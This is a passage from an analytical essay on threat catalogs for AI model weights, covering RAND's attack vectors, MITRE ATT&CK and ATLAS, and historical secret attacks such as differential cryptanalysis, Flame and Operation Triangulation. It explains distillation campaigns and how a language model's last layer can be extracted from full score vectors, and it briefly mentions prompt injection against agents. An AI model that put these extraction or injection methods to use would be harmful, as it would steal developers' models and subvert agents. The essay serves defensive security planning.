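Nobody takes a file in distillation. The imitator's model has different weights, often a different architecture, and may be much worse than the original at anything the questions didn't cover. Developers routinely use the method on their own models, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate in general. The victim also sold the answers, even if the buyer used a false name. On this view, the wrong is breach of contract, or fraud in opening the accounts, rather than theft. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, which is delicate for Anthropic because it had recently settled a copyright lawsuit over its own training data.

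RAND's 2024 report avoids the problem by covering "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights", and it describes distillation as a way to get a functional equivalent of the model. That makes sense if the main worry is misuse, because people can misuse a good enough imitation too. But a company that counts distillation as weight theft may overestimate what guarding its weights can achieve. Isolated servers and strict limits on staff access don't stop a customer from distilling a model by querying it, but verifying accounts and looking for coordinated requests can help.

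RAND describes distillation as repeatedly querying the target's paid service. The fraudulent accounts fit this description, but some newer methods fit it less well. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News, some laboratories secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and others bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. A laboratory that buys transcripts never has to contact Anthropic, so banning accounts won't stop it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations much harder to stop than direct requests.

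### Recovering the actual weights

Model extraction, unlike distillation, recovers the original model's parameters. For a very simple model, this takes only basic algebra. A model that multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant has 11 unknown numbers, so 11 well-chosen queries give enough equations to find them all. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to recover simple models from commercial prediction services.

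A language model has billions of weights in many layers, and each layer transforms the results of the one before, so the equations quickly become unmanageable. The last layer is an exception. It converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, by a single multiplication:

scores = W × h

Here h is the list of internal numbers and W is the grid of weights in the last layer. If h has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every set of 50,000 scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 1,024 full sets of scores can count the patterns to find the model's width, and then recover W except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

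Carlini and colleagues, in the 2024 work that RAND cites, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. The service didn't show the model's scores for every possible next token, so they reconstructed them using a feature that let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. OpenAI changed the service after the researchers reported the problem.

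The last layer is a small part of a large model. According to OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, a vocabulary of 50,257 and 175 billion parameters. Its last layer holds about 618 million of those parameters, or a third of one percent. RAND asks whether part of a model would be useful to an attacker, and the last layer alone wouldn't let anyone run the model. The older example in RAND's entry, a secret key recovered from mobile phone cards by repeated queries, is much less like extracting a language model than it sounds, because a key is tiny.

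There is no public case of an attacker extracting a commercial language model's weights this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the vector on the 2026 list, where it may be more dangerous. An unreleased model's width could itself be valuable to know, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could find it.

### Time from listing to observation

The gap between listing and observation depends heavily on which event counts as the first one:

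| Route and event | From the interim list, October 2023 | From the final list, May 30, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: PyTorch, December 2022 | 9 to 10 months before | 17 months before |
| Supply chain: Ultralytics, December 2024 | 13 to 14 months after | 6 months after |
| Distillation: ByteDance, December 2023 | 7 to 11 weeks after | 5 months before |
| Distillation: suspicion of DeepSeek, January 2025 | 15 to 16 months after | 8 months after |
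| Distillation: Anthropic's report, February 2026 | About 28 months after | Almost 21 months after |

For the supply chain, the PyTorch case is the better choice, and it makes the interval negative because the attack had already happened when RAND listed it and cited it as evidence. The later date makes sense only if one accepts that the PyTorch attacker was a researcher and excludes Ray because nobody poisoned its software. There may also have been earlier, less noticed attacks on AI developers.

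The ByteDance case shows that distillation was publicly known before the final list, though perhaps only on a small scale. Annotating data with another company's model is also a weaker form of copying than training on its answers throughout. Anthropic's report, published nearly two years after the final list, is the first in this record in which a victim describes large-scale distillation in detail. If RAND's experts had large-scale distillation in mind, they anticipated it by about half a year, since the US agencies say the large campaigns began in late 2024.

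### AI-specific vectors with no known case

Counting only the two routes with a long public record would flatter RAND's list, so the table includes all five of its AI-specific vectors.

| Vector in the 2024 list | Public evidence of real use | Known before the final list? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in machine learning software | Attacks through Ray | Yes |
| Supply-chain compromise | PyTorch, Ultralytics, LiteLLM | Yes |
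| Distillation | ByteDance, then large campaigns | Yes, on a small scale |
| Prompts that make a model run harmful code | Reported only in general terms | Not in RAND's examples |
| Model extraction | None | No |

The evidence for the fourth vector comes from Anthropic's September report, which lists prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw among the methods opportunistic criminals use. OpenClaw is a program that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. It is unclear from the list whether the injected prompts caused any code to run. The prompt injection entry that ATT&CK added in October also implies a real attack, but not necessarily one of this kind.

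Attackers have used at least three of the five vectors in the wild, and probably four. Few of these successes were forecasts by RAND's experts. When the final list came out, attackers had already exploited Ray and probably the PyTorch package, and ByteDance had partly admitted to using GPT's answers. If we still count large-scale distillation as a forecast, the experts had three open predictions and got one clearly right and one probably right. If each prediction had a 50 percent chance, at least two of the three would come true half the time.

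The list is about model weights, and the record supports it less well on that subject. No public report shows that an attacker used any of the five listed methods to copy a leading model's weights. Distillation came closest to serving the same purpose, but without copying the weights.

RAND's 2026 list adds two AI-specific vectors that would lower the score further, because both rest on research rather than observed incidents. They are the poisoned training data discussed earlier and leakage through coding assistants, for which the list cites CamoLeak, a flaw that could make GitHub's Copilot reveal private source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the list only on July 20, 2026, so there has been little time to confirm either vector.

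The feasibility scores are harder to judge than the list. RAND gave attackers below OC5 at most a 40 percent chance of succeeding at distillation. Seven laboratories have since collected answers in bulk, which suggests the score was too low, but collecting answers doesn't guarantee a useful copy. Alibaba can also spend far more than the $10 million that RAND allows an OC4 operation. Anthropic reports the campaigns it considers most notable, so the count may omit attempts that its defenses stopped early.

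## Attacks in use for years before the public learned of them

The incidents in the last section became public because somebody detected them and chose to publish. ATT&CK depends on the same two steps. If many attacks go undetected or unpublished, a catalog of reported attacks has a visibility bias, a gap between the attacks that happen and those that become public.

The strongest argument against requiring observation is that attacks can be in use for years before the public learns of them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors."

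### Missing attacks and missing kinds of attack

Hidden attacks certainly make a count of attacks too low, but they are weaker evidence that a catalog of observed techniques omits feasible ones. One published case is enough to list a technique, so the catalog misses a technique only if every use of it stays hidden.

Suppose each use of a technique has a 1 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that every use stays secret is less than 1 percent if attackers use it 500 times (0.99⁵⁰⁰), but about 90 percent if a careful intelligence service uses it ten times (0.99¹⁰). Real uses aren't independent, because one discovery often exposes a whole campaign. Still, the calculation shows that the methods missing from the public record are mostly rare ones that careful attackers save for a few targets. A theft of a leading AI model's weights could easily involve such methods.

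The bias also depends on who the victim is. *A Tale of Two Cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, compared public reports by security companies with those of independent research centers and found that the companies neglected attacks on civil society groups, which usually can't afford expensive protection. ATT&CK relies heavily on security companies' reports, so it probably has some of the same bias. An AI company can afford good security, but it may prefer not to publish what its investigators find.

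### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt data from cash machines. The cipher IBM developed became a US national standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, gives those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

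DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it combines bits of the message with bits of a secret key using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It then puts the result through lookup tables. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell what goes into the tables, but can get around this by comparing two messages, a and b, encrypted with the same key, k:

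(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

In differential cryptanalysis, the key cancels out when the attacker takes the difference between two inputs to a table, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing either input. The tables turn some input differences into particular output differences unusually often. In one of Coppersmith's examples, 8 of 32 possible input pairs give the same output difference, compared with 2 if they were spread evenly. The attacker follows the most likely differences through the rounds, looks for pairs of messages that produce the predicted differences, and uses those pairs to work out the key.

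IBM's team knew the method by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the design criteria secret. Publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Some of the ideas appeared in Bert Den Boer's 1988 attack on another cipher, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Later that year Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, reported breaking an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. The full cipher was much harder to break. According to Coppersmith, an attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen messages.

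Coppersmith admits he has strong opinions about DES, but the cipher supports this history. Its tables, public since the 1970s, resisted an attack that no outsider had yet described. Outside researchers had also worked out several of the design criteria from the tables alone.

The case shows that experts can keep a powerful method secret for 14 to 16 years. Coppersmith doesn't report that anyone used the method to read real messages, so the case isn't evidence of a secret attack. Under RAND's 2024 rule, IBM's knowledge alone wouldn't count as real-world use, though experts might still have voted that the vector was likely.

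### The forged Microsoft certificate, 2008 to 2012

In May 2012, investigators found Flame, an espionage program aimed at computers in the Middle East. On June 3, Microsoft (2012) warned that attackers were using unauthorized certificates derived from one of its certificate authorities. Windows checks a program's signature to determine whether the program comes from Microsoft, and a certificate confirms whose signature it is.

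A digital signature covers a short fingerprint calculated from a file, in this case with the MD5 method, rather than the file itself. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker picks two different beginnings, one harmless and one useful to them, and calculates extra data to add to each until the fingerprints match.

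Flame's makers combined such a collision with certificates from a Microsoft licensing service to sign code as if it came from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the certificate wouldn't have worked on Windows Vista or later without further steps by the attackers. They also had to intercept the connection between the victim's computer and Windows Update so that the computer would accept Flame as an official update.

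In 2008, Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI helped break the security of encrypted websites with an MD5 collision, and he published the method in June 2009. CWI reports that Stevens at first assumed the Flame malware used this attack, but his forensic software showed that it used a completely new variant. In a statement reprinted in *Flame y MD5*, Stevens thought it reasonable to assume that the variant was already in development before June 2009. Fillinger and Stevens later worked out more of its details in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*.

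The date of first use is unknown. If Stevens is right, at least three years passed between development and discovery, but the attackers may have used the certificate for only part of that time.

This case supports RAND's argument less than it might seem to, because only the variant of the attack was secret. By 2009, anyone who followed the research had a good reason to stop signing certificates with MD5. A catalog that accepted proofs of concept could have listed forged certificates about three years before Flame became public, while one that required a reported attack would have had to wait for Flame or another case.

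### Operation Triangulation, 2019 to 2023

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2023) noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its own office Wi-Fi. Each phone had received an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which it processed without alerting the owner. The attachment took over the phone, downloaded spyware and deleted itself. The oldest traces were from 2019, and the attacks were continuing when Kaspersky published its findings in June 2023. ATT&CK's record, as copied in Y-Security's *C0054 Operation Triangulation* (2025), dates the first activity to January 2019.

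The attack used four flaws that Apple didn't know about. One of them let the attackers bypass a hardware protection for the most sensitive parts of the phone's memory. Larin (2023) explains in *Operation Triangulation* that the attackers wrote data to parts of the chip that Apple's own software never used, along with a code calculated by an undocumented method. Larin found no mention of this feature in the phone's software or in public source code. He guesses that engineers or the factory used it for testing, or that Apple included it by mistake, and says he doesn't know how the attackers learned about it.

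The 2019 traces show that the campaign was active then, but not that it was already using these flaws. The attackers could have replaced their exploits several times in four years, so it is unknown how long they used the hardware feature.

| Case | Earliest known date | First public knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM knew it by 1974 | Some ideas in 1988, the method in 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
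| Flame's forged certificate | Probably in development before June 2009, first use unknown | June 2012 | At least 3 years from development, if Stevens is right |
| Operation Triangulation | Infections from January 2019 | June 2023 | Almost 4½ years |

Averaging these gaps would not give a typical delay, because the cases are well known partly for their long delays and the table can't include attacks that are still secret.

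A discovery may also reveal only part of what the attackers had. In March 2026, Google and iVerify reported on Coruna, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) found that one of the toolkit's five exploits for the core of the phone's operating system was an updated version of an exploit used in the Triangulation campaign. The other four shared its code, but Kaspersky hadn't seen them in that campaign, despite investigating it for more than six months. The developers wrote two of the four after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, which suggests that the other two may already have existed.

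A customer of a surveillance company used Coruna first. Other attackers later used it in Ukraine and in financially motivated attacks in China. So a catalog that leaves out a method because only states can use it may have to add it a few years later.

### How long flaws stay secret

In 2017, RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. Their data came from a group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. The researchers didn't name the group, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

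The zero-day flaws in a RAND study lasted an average of 6.9 years from first private discovery to public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times, so whoever held a flaw could have used it for most of its life.

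Federal Times reported that 40 percent of the flaws were still secret, while Motherboard reported more than half.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and may be unusual. A group that builds exploits has reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, so ordinary flaws may not last as long. The study also measured when flaws became public, but a potential victim's main worry is that a hostile government has found the same flaw in secret. It measured how long somebody knew about a flaw, and any attack that used the flaw can be much shorter.

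The figure of 6.9 years may also be too high for 2026, because the data end ten years ago and AI models have since made flaws much easier to find. Estimates of missed exploitation such as LEV don't help here, because they cover only flaws that already have a CVE number.

### When a broad entry already covers a secret attack

Defenders of ATT&CK can reply that exploiting a new flaw is rarely a new kind of action. Triangulation supports them fairly well. MITRE ATT&CK lists 20 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, and only two involve exploiting flaws. The others are familiar spyware behavior, such as recording through the microphone, tracking the phone's location and copying text messages. Even the attack on the phone's protected memory fits MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* (2017), a technique that MITRE added in October 2017, more than a year before the first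 known infection.

ATT&CK covered the first step less well. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Client Execution* (2023), the mobile entry that describes iMessage attacks needing no action by the victim, dates from August 2023, almost three months after Kaspersky's disclosure. Researchers had found FORCEDENTRY, an earlier attack of this kind, in 2021, so secrecy doesn't explain the delay.

An older entry, Glexia's *Exploit via Radio Interfaces*, came closer. It is a copy of a technique that MITRE has since withdrawn, and it includes text messages designed to exploit flaws in the phone that receives them. In early ATT&CK data kept by MISP, a project for sharing threat information, the entry on such messages cites a 2009 research demonstration against the iPhone. Under MITRE's current rule, a demonstration alone wouldn't be enough to admit a technique. The early warning for this step therefore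 came from a looser admission rule as well as a broad description.

The other two cases are older than ATT&CK, so they can only be checked against its current techniques. ATT&CK now covers signing malicious code and intercepting communication between two computers, which together describe much of what Flame did. But Microsoft would not have learned from either description that it should stop using MD5. An analyst looking for suspicious signatures would have seen one that appeared to be Microsoft's own.

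A broad entry would have been nearly useless against differential cryptanalysis, because everyone designing a cipher in 1974 already knew that spies try to break codes. RAND's vector for encryption vulnerabilities would cover the attack, and ATT&CK has techniques for intercepting traffic. IBM's team needed to know the specific method, because that determined which lookup tables were safe.

So a broad entry helps if it leads to a defense that works without knowing the particular flaw. Kaspersky found Triangulation by monitoring its own network, before it knew anything about the flaws. It also thought Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that turns off some features attackers often exploit, would probably have helped. In its entry on client execution, MITRE recommends installing updates and being wary of messages from strangers. That advice is weaker against a secret attack, because Apple can't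 fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and Triangulation's victims never saw the message.

Some secret methods don't fit any existing entry. In 1975, governments still kept compromising emanations secret. A catalog of reported attacks from that year might have had an entry on eavesdropping, but that entry would hardly have led anyone to shield a silent machine.

ATT&CK is probably safer to rely on for detection than for design. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to take familiar steps that analysts can watch for, but a building's designer has to choose particular materials, locks and suppliers in advance.

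### What could count against a secret attack

The argument from secrecy can justify almost any entry, because when nobody has reported an attack, the entry's supporters can answer that a good spy wouldn't get caught. ATT&CK's underreported category and RAND's rule on private testimony both allow this argument, so editors need some way to limit its use.

A lack of public reports is never evidence that an attack is in use, and its strength as evidence against use depends on how likely the attack is to go unreported. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some state uses a certain method, and that such use would stay unreported 90 percent of the time. If no report appears, the chance drops only to about 47 percent. If the method were so conspicuous that its use would stay unreported only 5 percent of the time, the chance would drop to about 5 percent. The initial 50 percent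 has to come from other evidence, such as a demonstration, a similar attack or a credible witness.

DES shows that reasoning from secrecy alone can mislead people. According to Coppersmith, many people took IBM's silence about the design as a sign of a hidden weakness, or "trap door". The NSA was involved, but the secret was that the cipher was stronger than it looked.

Some secret attacks leave traces that people can look for later. Stevens's software can detect a wide range of MD5 collisions, including unknown ones, from the forged certificate itself. Kaspersky published a way to check iPhone backups for signs of Triangulation. A thorough search that found nothing would count against a claim that such an attack was common, but much less against a claim that somebody used it once.

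Exposed toolkits also provide evidence, because they show what attackers had, not just what victims noticed. Coruna is one example, and RAND cites the 2017 press reports on the CIA's hacking tools. If several large collections of a state's tools contained nothing related to a proposed attack, the case for listing it would be weaker. But software collections provide little evidence about bribery or hidden microphones, and agencies may keep their best tools elsewhere. ATT&CK also cannot use leaked collections, because MITRE bans leaked material.

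Failed tests and physical limits can also count against an entry. If skilled testers with a realistic budget repeatedly fail to carry out an attack, it is probably harder than the entry's supporters think. Physical limits matter most for claims such as that an attacker could read a whole model through a side channel.

An expert who says a secret attack is real often can't describe the case, but may still be able to say what access the attack needs, what traces it leaves and roughly how many separate cases there are. Editors could check some of those details without learning the secret. If the expert can't give any, or treats every failed search as proof of the attackers' skill, the entry rests entirely on trust in the expert.

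## How the lists should be used and kept current

Waiting for a public report is much worse for some readers of a threat catalog than for others, because some defenses take much longer to put in place. An analyst who reads about a new attack can have a software rule in place to detect it within days. A company that needs a shielded building has to find a site, hire contractors and vet the people who will work there.

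### An illustration of lead time

Suppose attackers start using a new route in January 2030, the public learns of it two years later, and the protection against it takes four years to build. If work starts only when the public learns of the route, the protection will be ready in January 2036, six years after the attacks began. Starting earlier would shorten that gap.

| What prompts the company to start | Work starts | Protection ready | Exposure after first use |
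|---|---|---|---|
| A theoretical argument | January 2026 | January 2030 | None |
| A laboratory demonstration | January 2028 | January 2032 | 2 years |
| A public report of an attack | January 2032 | January 2036 | 6 years |

The company that waits for a report is exposed for six years, two while the attack is secret and four while it builds a defense. If analysts can catch the same attack with a detection rule, they can write one within days of the report, so they are exposed for about two years. Working faster after the report wouldn't have helped them, because that exposure is all due to secrecy.

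Attacks can stay secret for longer than the two years assumed here. Operation Triangulation, the iPhone spying campaign, stayed hidden for almost four and a half years. With that delay, the company that waits would be exposed for about eight and a half years.

However, the table assumes that the attack will eventually be used. Someone deciding in 2026 doesn't know whether that will first happen in 2030, in 2045 or never.

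### The cost of protecting against attacks that never come

Suppose the protection costs $30 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that thieves would otherwise use the route successfully against this company. The protection is worth buying only if the theft would do more than $300 million of damage, or more than $3 billion if the chance is 1 percent. A company with ten such routes on its list would need $300 million to close them all. If the routes are independent and the 10 percent figure is right for each, there is about a 35 percent chance that thieves would not have succeeded with any of them.

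A protection that loses the company money could still be worth having for the public, which would bear much of the harm if thieves misused the weights.

Planning is much cheaper than building. Suppose that choosing a site and drawing up designs costs $1 million and takes the first of the four years. A company that does only this in advance, then waits for a report before building, is exposed for five years instead of six, so it pays $1 million to avoid one year of exposure. Building everything early avoids all six years but costs $5 million for each. This supports the advice of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues to plan slow items now even if the full work is years away. They also consider the measures in their first three security levels for research insights practical enough that AI companies can probably begin on them today, whatever threats the companies expect.

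Companies can also favor protections that work against several entries. Limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights helps against a stolen password, a bribed engineer and an unknown software flaw, so it is reasonable even if one of those attacks never happens. Soundproofing a meeting room helps against little except eavesdropping, so the case for it depends much more on the evidence for that threat.

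### Which evidence is enough for which use

These costs suggest different rules for different readers:

| Use | Entries to act on |
|---|---|
| Writing detection rules | Observed attacks, with details of how attackers carried them out |
| Planning tests by red teams | Observed and demonstrated attacks, plus a few theoretical ones that need testing |
| Choosing which software flaws to fix | Exploited flaws, then those with a high forecast of exploitation |
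| Designing devices that stay in service for decades | Observed and demonstrated attacks, plus theoretical ones with strong technical support |
| Planning buildings, staff vetting and suppliers | All of these and hypothesized vectors, starting with cheap steps |

Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK for most of the work in the first two rows, including as a research roadmap for testers who want to develop methods that common defenses miss. It works well for planning spending on software and monitoring but badly for planning spending on protections that take years, because people who plan only from observed techniques have no reason to start early.

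A company can use both kinds of list without contradicting itself. For example, its analysts can ignore an unproven side channel while its architects leave room for shielding in a new building. Problems are more likely if the company copies both lists into one spreadsheet and counts the entries it has covered.

### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a well-known case of governments and companies paying for a protection that takes years to put in place, before any attack has been observed. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the main methods then used to exchange keys and sign messages, including RSA. Nobody has publicly reported an attacker doing this. NIST asked for replacement methods in 2016, the White House in 2022 set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems, and NIST published the first standards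 for the new methods in 2024.

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a suitable computer exists, so the exposure starts before the attack is possible. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting deadline in a short formula. An organization is already late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes, and z is the time until attackers can break the old encryption. For example, if data must stay secret for ten years, the migration takes eight and the attack becomes possible in fifteen, the total of eighteen is three years too many. Whatever the organization encrypts the old way in the last three years of its migration will still be sensitive when attackers can read it.

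The formula applies less strongly to model weights than to state secrets or medical records. A thief could copy an encrypted model now and hope to decrypt it in 2040, but by then the model would probably have little commercial value.

Switching early to a new encryption method also has risks. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's process, had survived years of study. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had relied on it alone would have been worse off than before. Many systems therefore combine a new method with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both.

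The replacements faced another challenge on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family that includes the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal Claude model had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than the exponential time that designers of such systems count on. Running the attack would still take a large quantum computer.

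The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the attack doesn't break either standard. The group expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue the move. NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it remains confident in its standards.

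In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch for a different reason. They cited unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check the discoveries, just as they can't check the vectors that RAND listed on private testimony, so for now this part of the case rests on trust in the officials.

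The responses are a good model for handling an unproven attack. Within days, a panel examined a specific claim and said which systems the claim affected and what the panel expected next. This allowed people to take the result seriously without abandoning ten years of work. In 2025, NIST had also chosen a backup method, HQC, that relies on different mathematics, in case problems emerged with lattices.

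Most hypothesized vectors have weaker support than the quantum threat. Shor's algorithm has been proven to work, so the main uncertainty is when somebody will build a machine that can run it. There is no comparable proof that a state will storm a data center or that a planted employee will reach the weights. The quantum precedent justifies acting early on a precise, well-understood attack when replacing the vulnerable systems takes many years, but it doesn't justify building defenses against every route an expert considers possible.

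### How maintainers update the lists today

ATT&CK has the most regular schedule. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the catalog had three major releases each in 2018 and 2019, and has had one every April and October since October 2020. Small releases in between correct typos and data but don't usually add content. MITRE preserves nearly all the old versions of the site.

If reports of new attacks arrive evenly through the year, a six-month release cycle delays them by three months on average, even if the editors accept each one immediately. In November 2025, just after the October release, Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign run largely by an AI agent. SCYTHE reports that an AI-orchestrated campaign was added to ATT&CK in the release of April 28, 2026. If this is the same campaign, as seems likely, MITRE listed it in the first scheduled release after the disruption, more than five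 months later.

MITRE lists 18 updates to ATLAS from June 2021 to October 2025, at irregular intervals of one to seven months. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced a change to monthly releases, which cuts the average wait for the next release to about two weeks. They also describe more than 20 new case studies from a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, so much of the new evidence depends on organizations that chose to take part.

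The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix has changed much less. MITRE added a machine-readable version on October 1, 2025, within weeks of the first release. Since then, the matrix's news list, which runs to the end of April 2026, shows talks but no new techniques. Contributors have to send an email. The other embedded-device catalog, EMB3D, has changed almost as little. MITRE lists only one change in its June 2026 release, a way to share links to a mapping tool.

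| List | Latest known change to its entries | Who proposes changes |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | October 2026, with new entries twice a year | Anyone with evidence of real use |
| ATLAS | Monthly releases since spring 2026 | Anyone, through an online process |
| Embedded Systems Threat Matrix | Autumn 2025 | Anyone, by email |
| RAND's vectors for model weights | May 2024 | Experts whom RAND consults |
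| RAND's vectors for research insights | July 2026 | Experts whom RAND consults |

RAND's reports don't change after publication. The 2026 report doesn't update the 2024 one, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their security levels for insights as an addition to the earlier levels for weights. A company using the reports to protect weights in December 2026 is therefore still relying on feasibility scores from May 2024.

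One of their own figures suggests that such scores can age quickly. They write that, for language models released from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, training an imitation of a 2024 model in late 2026 would take only about a thirteenth as much computing power as in 2024. RAND's classes of attackers have fixed budgets, so distillation may have become much more feasible for the weaker classes without any change in the published scores.

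An advantage of a fixed report is that everyone who cites it means the same text, and the meaning of a policy that refers to SL3 won't change suddenly. MITRE gets some of this benefit by numbering its releases. It also gives each ATT&CK entry a version number, but readers can learn little about the evidence from it. Strom and colleagues count new examples of real use as a minor change, in the same class as a revised reference, so a technique can go from one known case to twenty with only minor changes to its version number.

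### Removing, replacing and restoring entries

MITRE revokes an ATT&CK entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry dropped without a replacement. Deprecated entries no longer appear in the main grid of techniques but stay in the data, while deleted entries are removed from the data entirely.

Strom and colleagues say that editors may remove an entry from ATT&CK when it is "no longer beneficial to track", for example because they have merged two ideas. They don't list attackers abandoning a technique as a reason. The nine revocations that MITRE lists for industrial control systems in April 2026 fit this description, because each technique moved under a broader one. Default Credentials, for instance, became part of Insecure Credentials. Removal from ATT&CK is therefore poor evidence that attackers have stopped using a technique.

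In October 2025, MITRE also restored Abuse Accessibility Features, a mobile technique that had been missing for more than five years. A year later it restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, missing for four. MITRE didn't explain either decision in the release notes, so it isn't clear whether attackers had returned to these techniques or the editors had changed their minds about how to organize them. Keeping the old text made both corrections easier.

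Reorganizing a catalog creates work for everyone who depends on it. In April 2026 MITRE split one ATT&CK tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and SCYTHE advised users to search their detection rules and documents for the old name. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* describes ATT&CK Sync, a set of tools for projects that were built on one release and fall behind with every new one. This extra work is a good reason not to reorganize a catalog every month, but a much weaker reason not to add entries every month.

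### Is CAPEC still maintained?

CAPEC is MITRE's older dictionary of attack patterns, both observed and theoretical. MITRE still publishes it but appears to have stopped developing it.

MITRE's *News & Events* (2023) announces version 3.9 of CAPEC on January 24, 2023, with four new patterns and 56 updated ones. The previous version, from September 2022, added ten patterns and updated 214. MITRE then surveyed CAPEC's users and, in the last news item, from March 2023, thanked them for responding. MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* was still the latest list in September 2026, with the same 559 patterns.

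CAPEC has gone almost four years without a release, though it had two in 2022. Its links to ATT&CK date from version 12, and ATT&CK is now at version 20. MITRE hasn't announced that CAPEC is closed, and it promised future updates in a 2023 notice.

Some people still use CAPEC. In the GitHub post *Drop support for CAPEC ID*, jayjacobs (2025) counted 14,806 entries with a CAPEC number, from 256 organizations, in the CVE list of known flaws. He or she suggested dropping the field because CVE users had ranked it at the very bottom for value in an April 2025 survey. The low ranking doesn't show that the patterns are wrong, since SQL injection, for example, works the same way as it did in 2023.

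Readers can't tell which CAPEC patterns are still accurate and which nobody has looked at in years. CAPEC also lacks anything discovered since its last release, including most attacks on AI agents. ATT&CK's design paper directs readers who want fuller coverage to CAPEC, which is no longer growing.

To avoid the same outcome for ATT&CK, MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council in February 2026 to support the program's long-term sustainability and integrity. The council gives outsiders a place to object if the work slows down, but it can't replace the staff who read reports and write entries.

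### Suggested upkeep for lists of observed attacks

Neither MITRE nor RAND has adopted the rules in this part and the next as a set. They follow from the problems described above.

A list of observed attacks should add new entries quickly. ATT&CK could publish entries as soon as its editors accept them, mark them as provisional until the next full release, and limit reorganizations to April and October. Users who want stability could ignore the provisional entries. MITRE already warns that it gets too many contributions to answer each one, so faster publication would require more staff or stricter screening of submissions.

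Editors also need more incidents to draw on. Strom and colleagues point out that a victim can often describe the technique without revealing the sensitive or damaging parts of the incident. For example, an AI company could report that an intruder reached its model storage through a stolen access token without naming the employee or the model. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem* asks security teams, vendors and governments to share such reports, listing the ATT&CK techniques they have seen used against real production systems.

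Such sightings can supply data on how often attackers use a technique, and each entry should show the date of the latest report. An analyst could then treat a technique last seen in 2016 differently from one reported last week. Editors shouldn't delete the older entry, because attackers can return to a neglected method and the people who share sightings may not be the people under attack.

### Suggested upkeep for lists of hypothesized attacks

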